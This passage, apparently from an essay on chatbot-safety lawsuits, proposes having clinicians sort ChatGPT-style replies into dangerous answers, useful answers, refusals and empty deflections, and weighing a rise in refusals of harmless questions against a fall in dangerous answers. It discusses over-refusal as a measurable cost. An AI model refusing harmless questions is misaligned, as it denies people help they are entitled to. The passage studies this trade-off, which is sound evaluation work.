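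The test should also include dangerous prompts, and clinicians should sort the replies into dangerous answers, useful answers, refusals and empty deflections. If refusals of harmless questions rise by 4 percentage points but dangerous answers fall from 10% to 1%, the suit may have done more good than harm. The extra refusals bring no benefit if the rate of dangerous answers stays the same.

Outsiders can start such a test now for future suits, but they can no longer run it on ChatGPT as it was in July 2025, with its original filters and instructions. OpenAI may still be able to reconstruct that system, or at least count refusals in the conversations it has kept. The judge handling the California cases could order the company to do either, and the results would help both sides argue about what a reasonable safeguard is.
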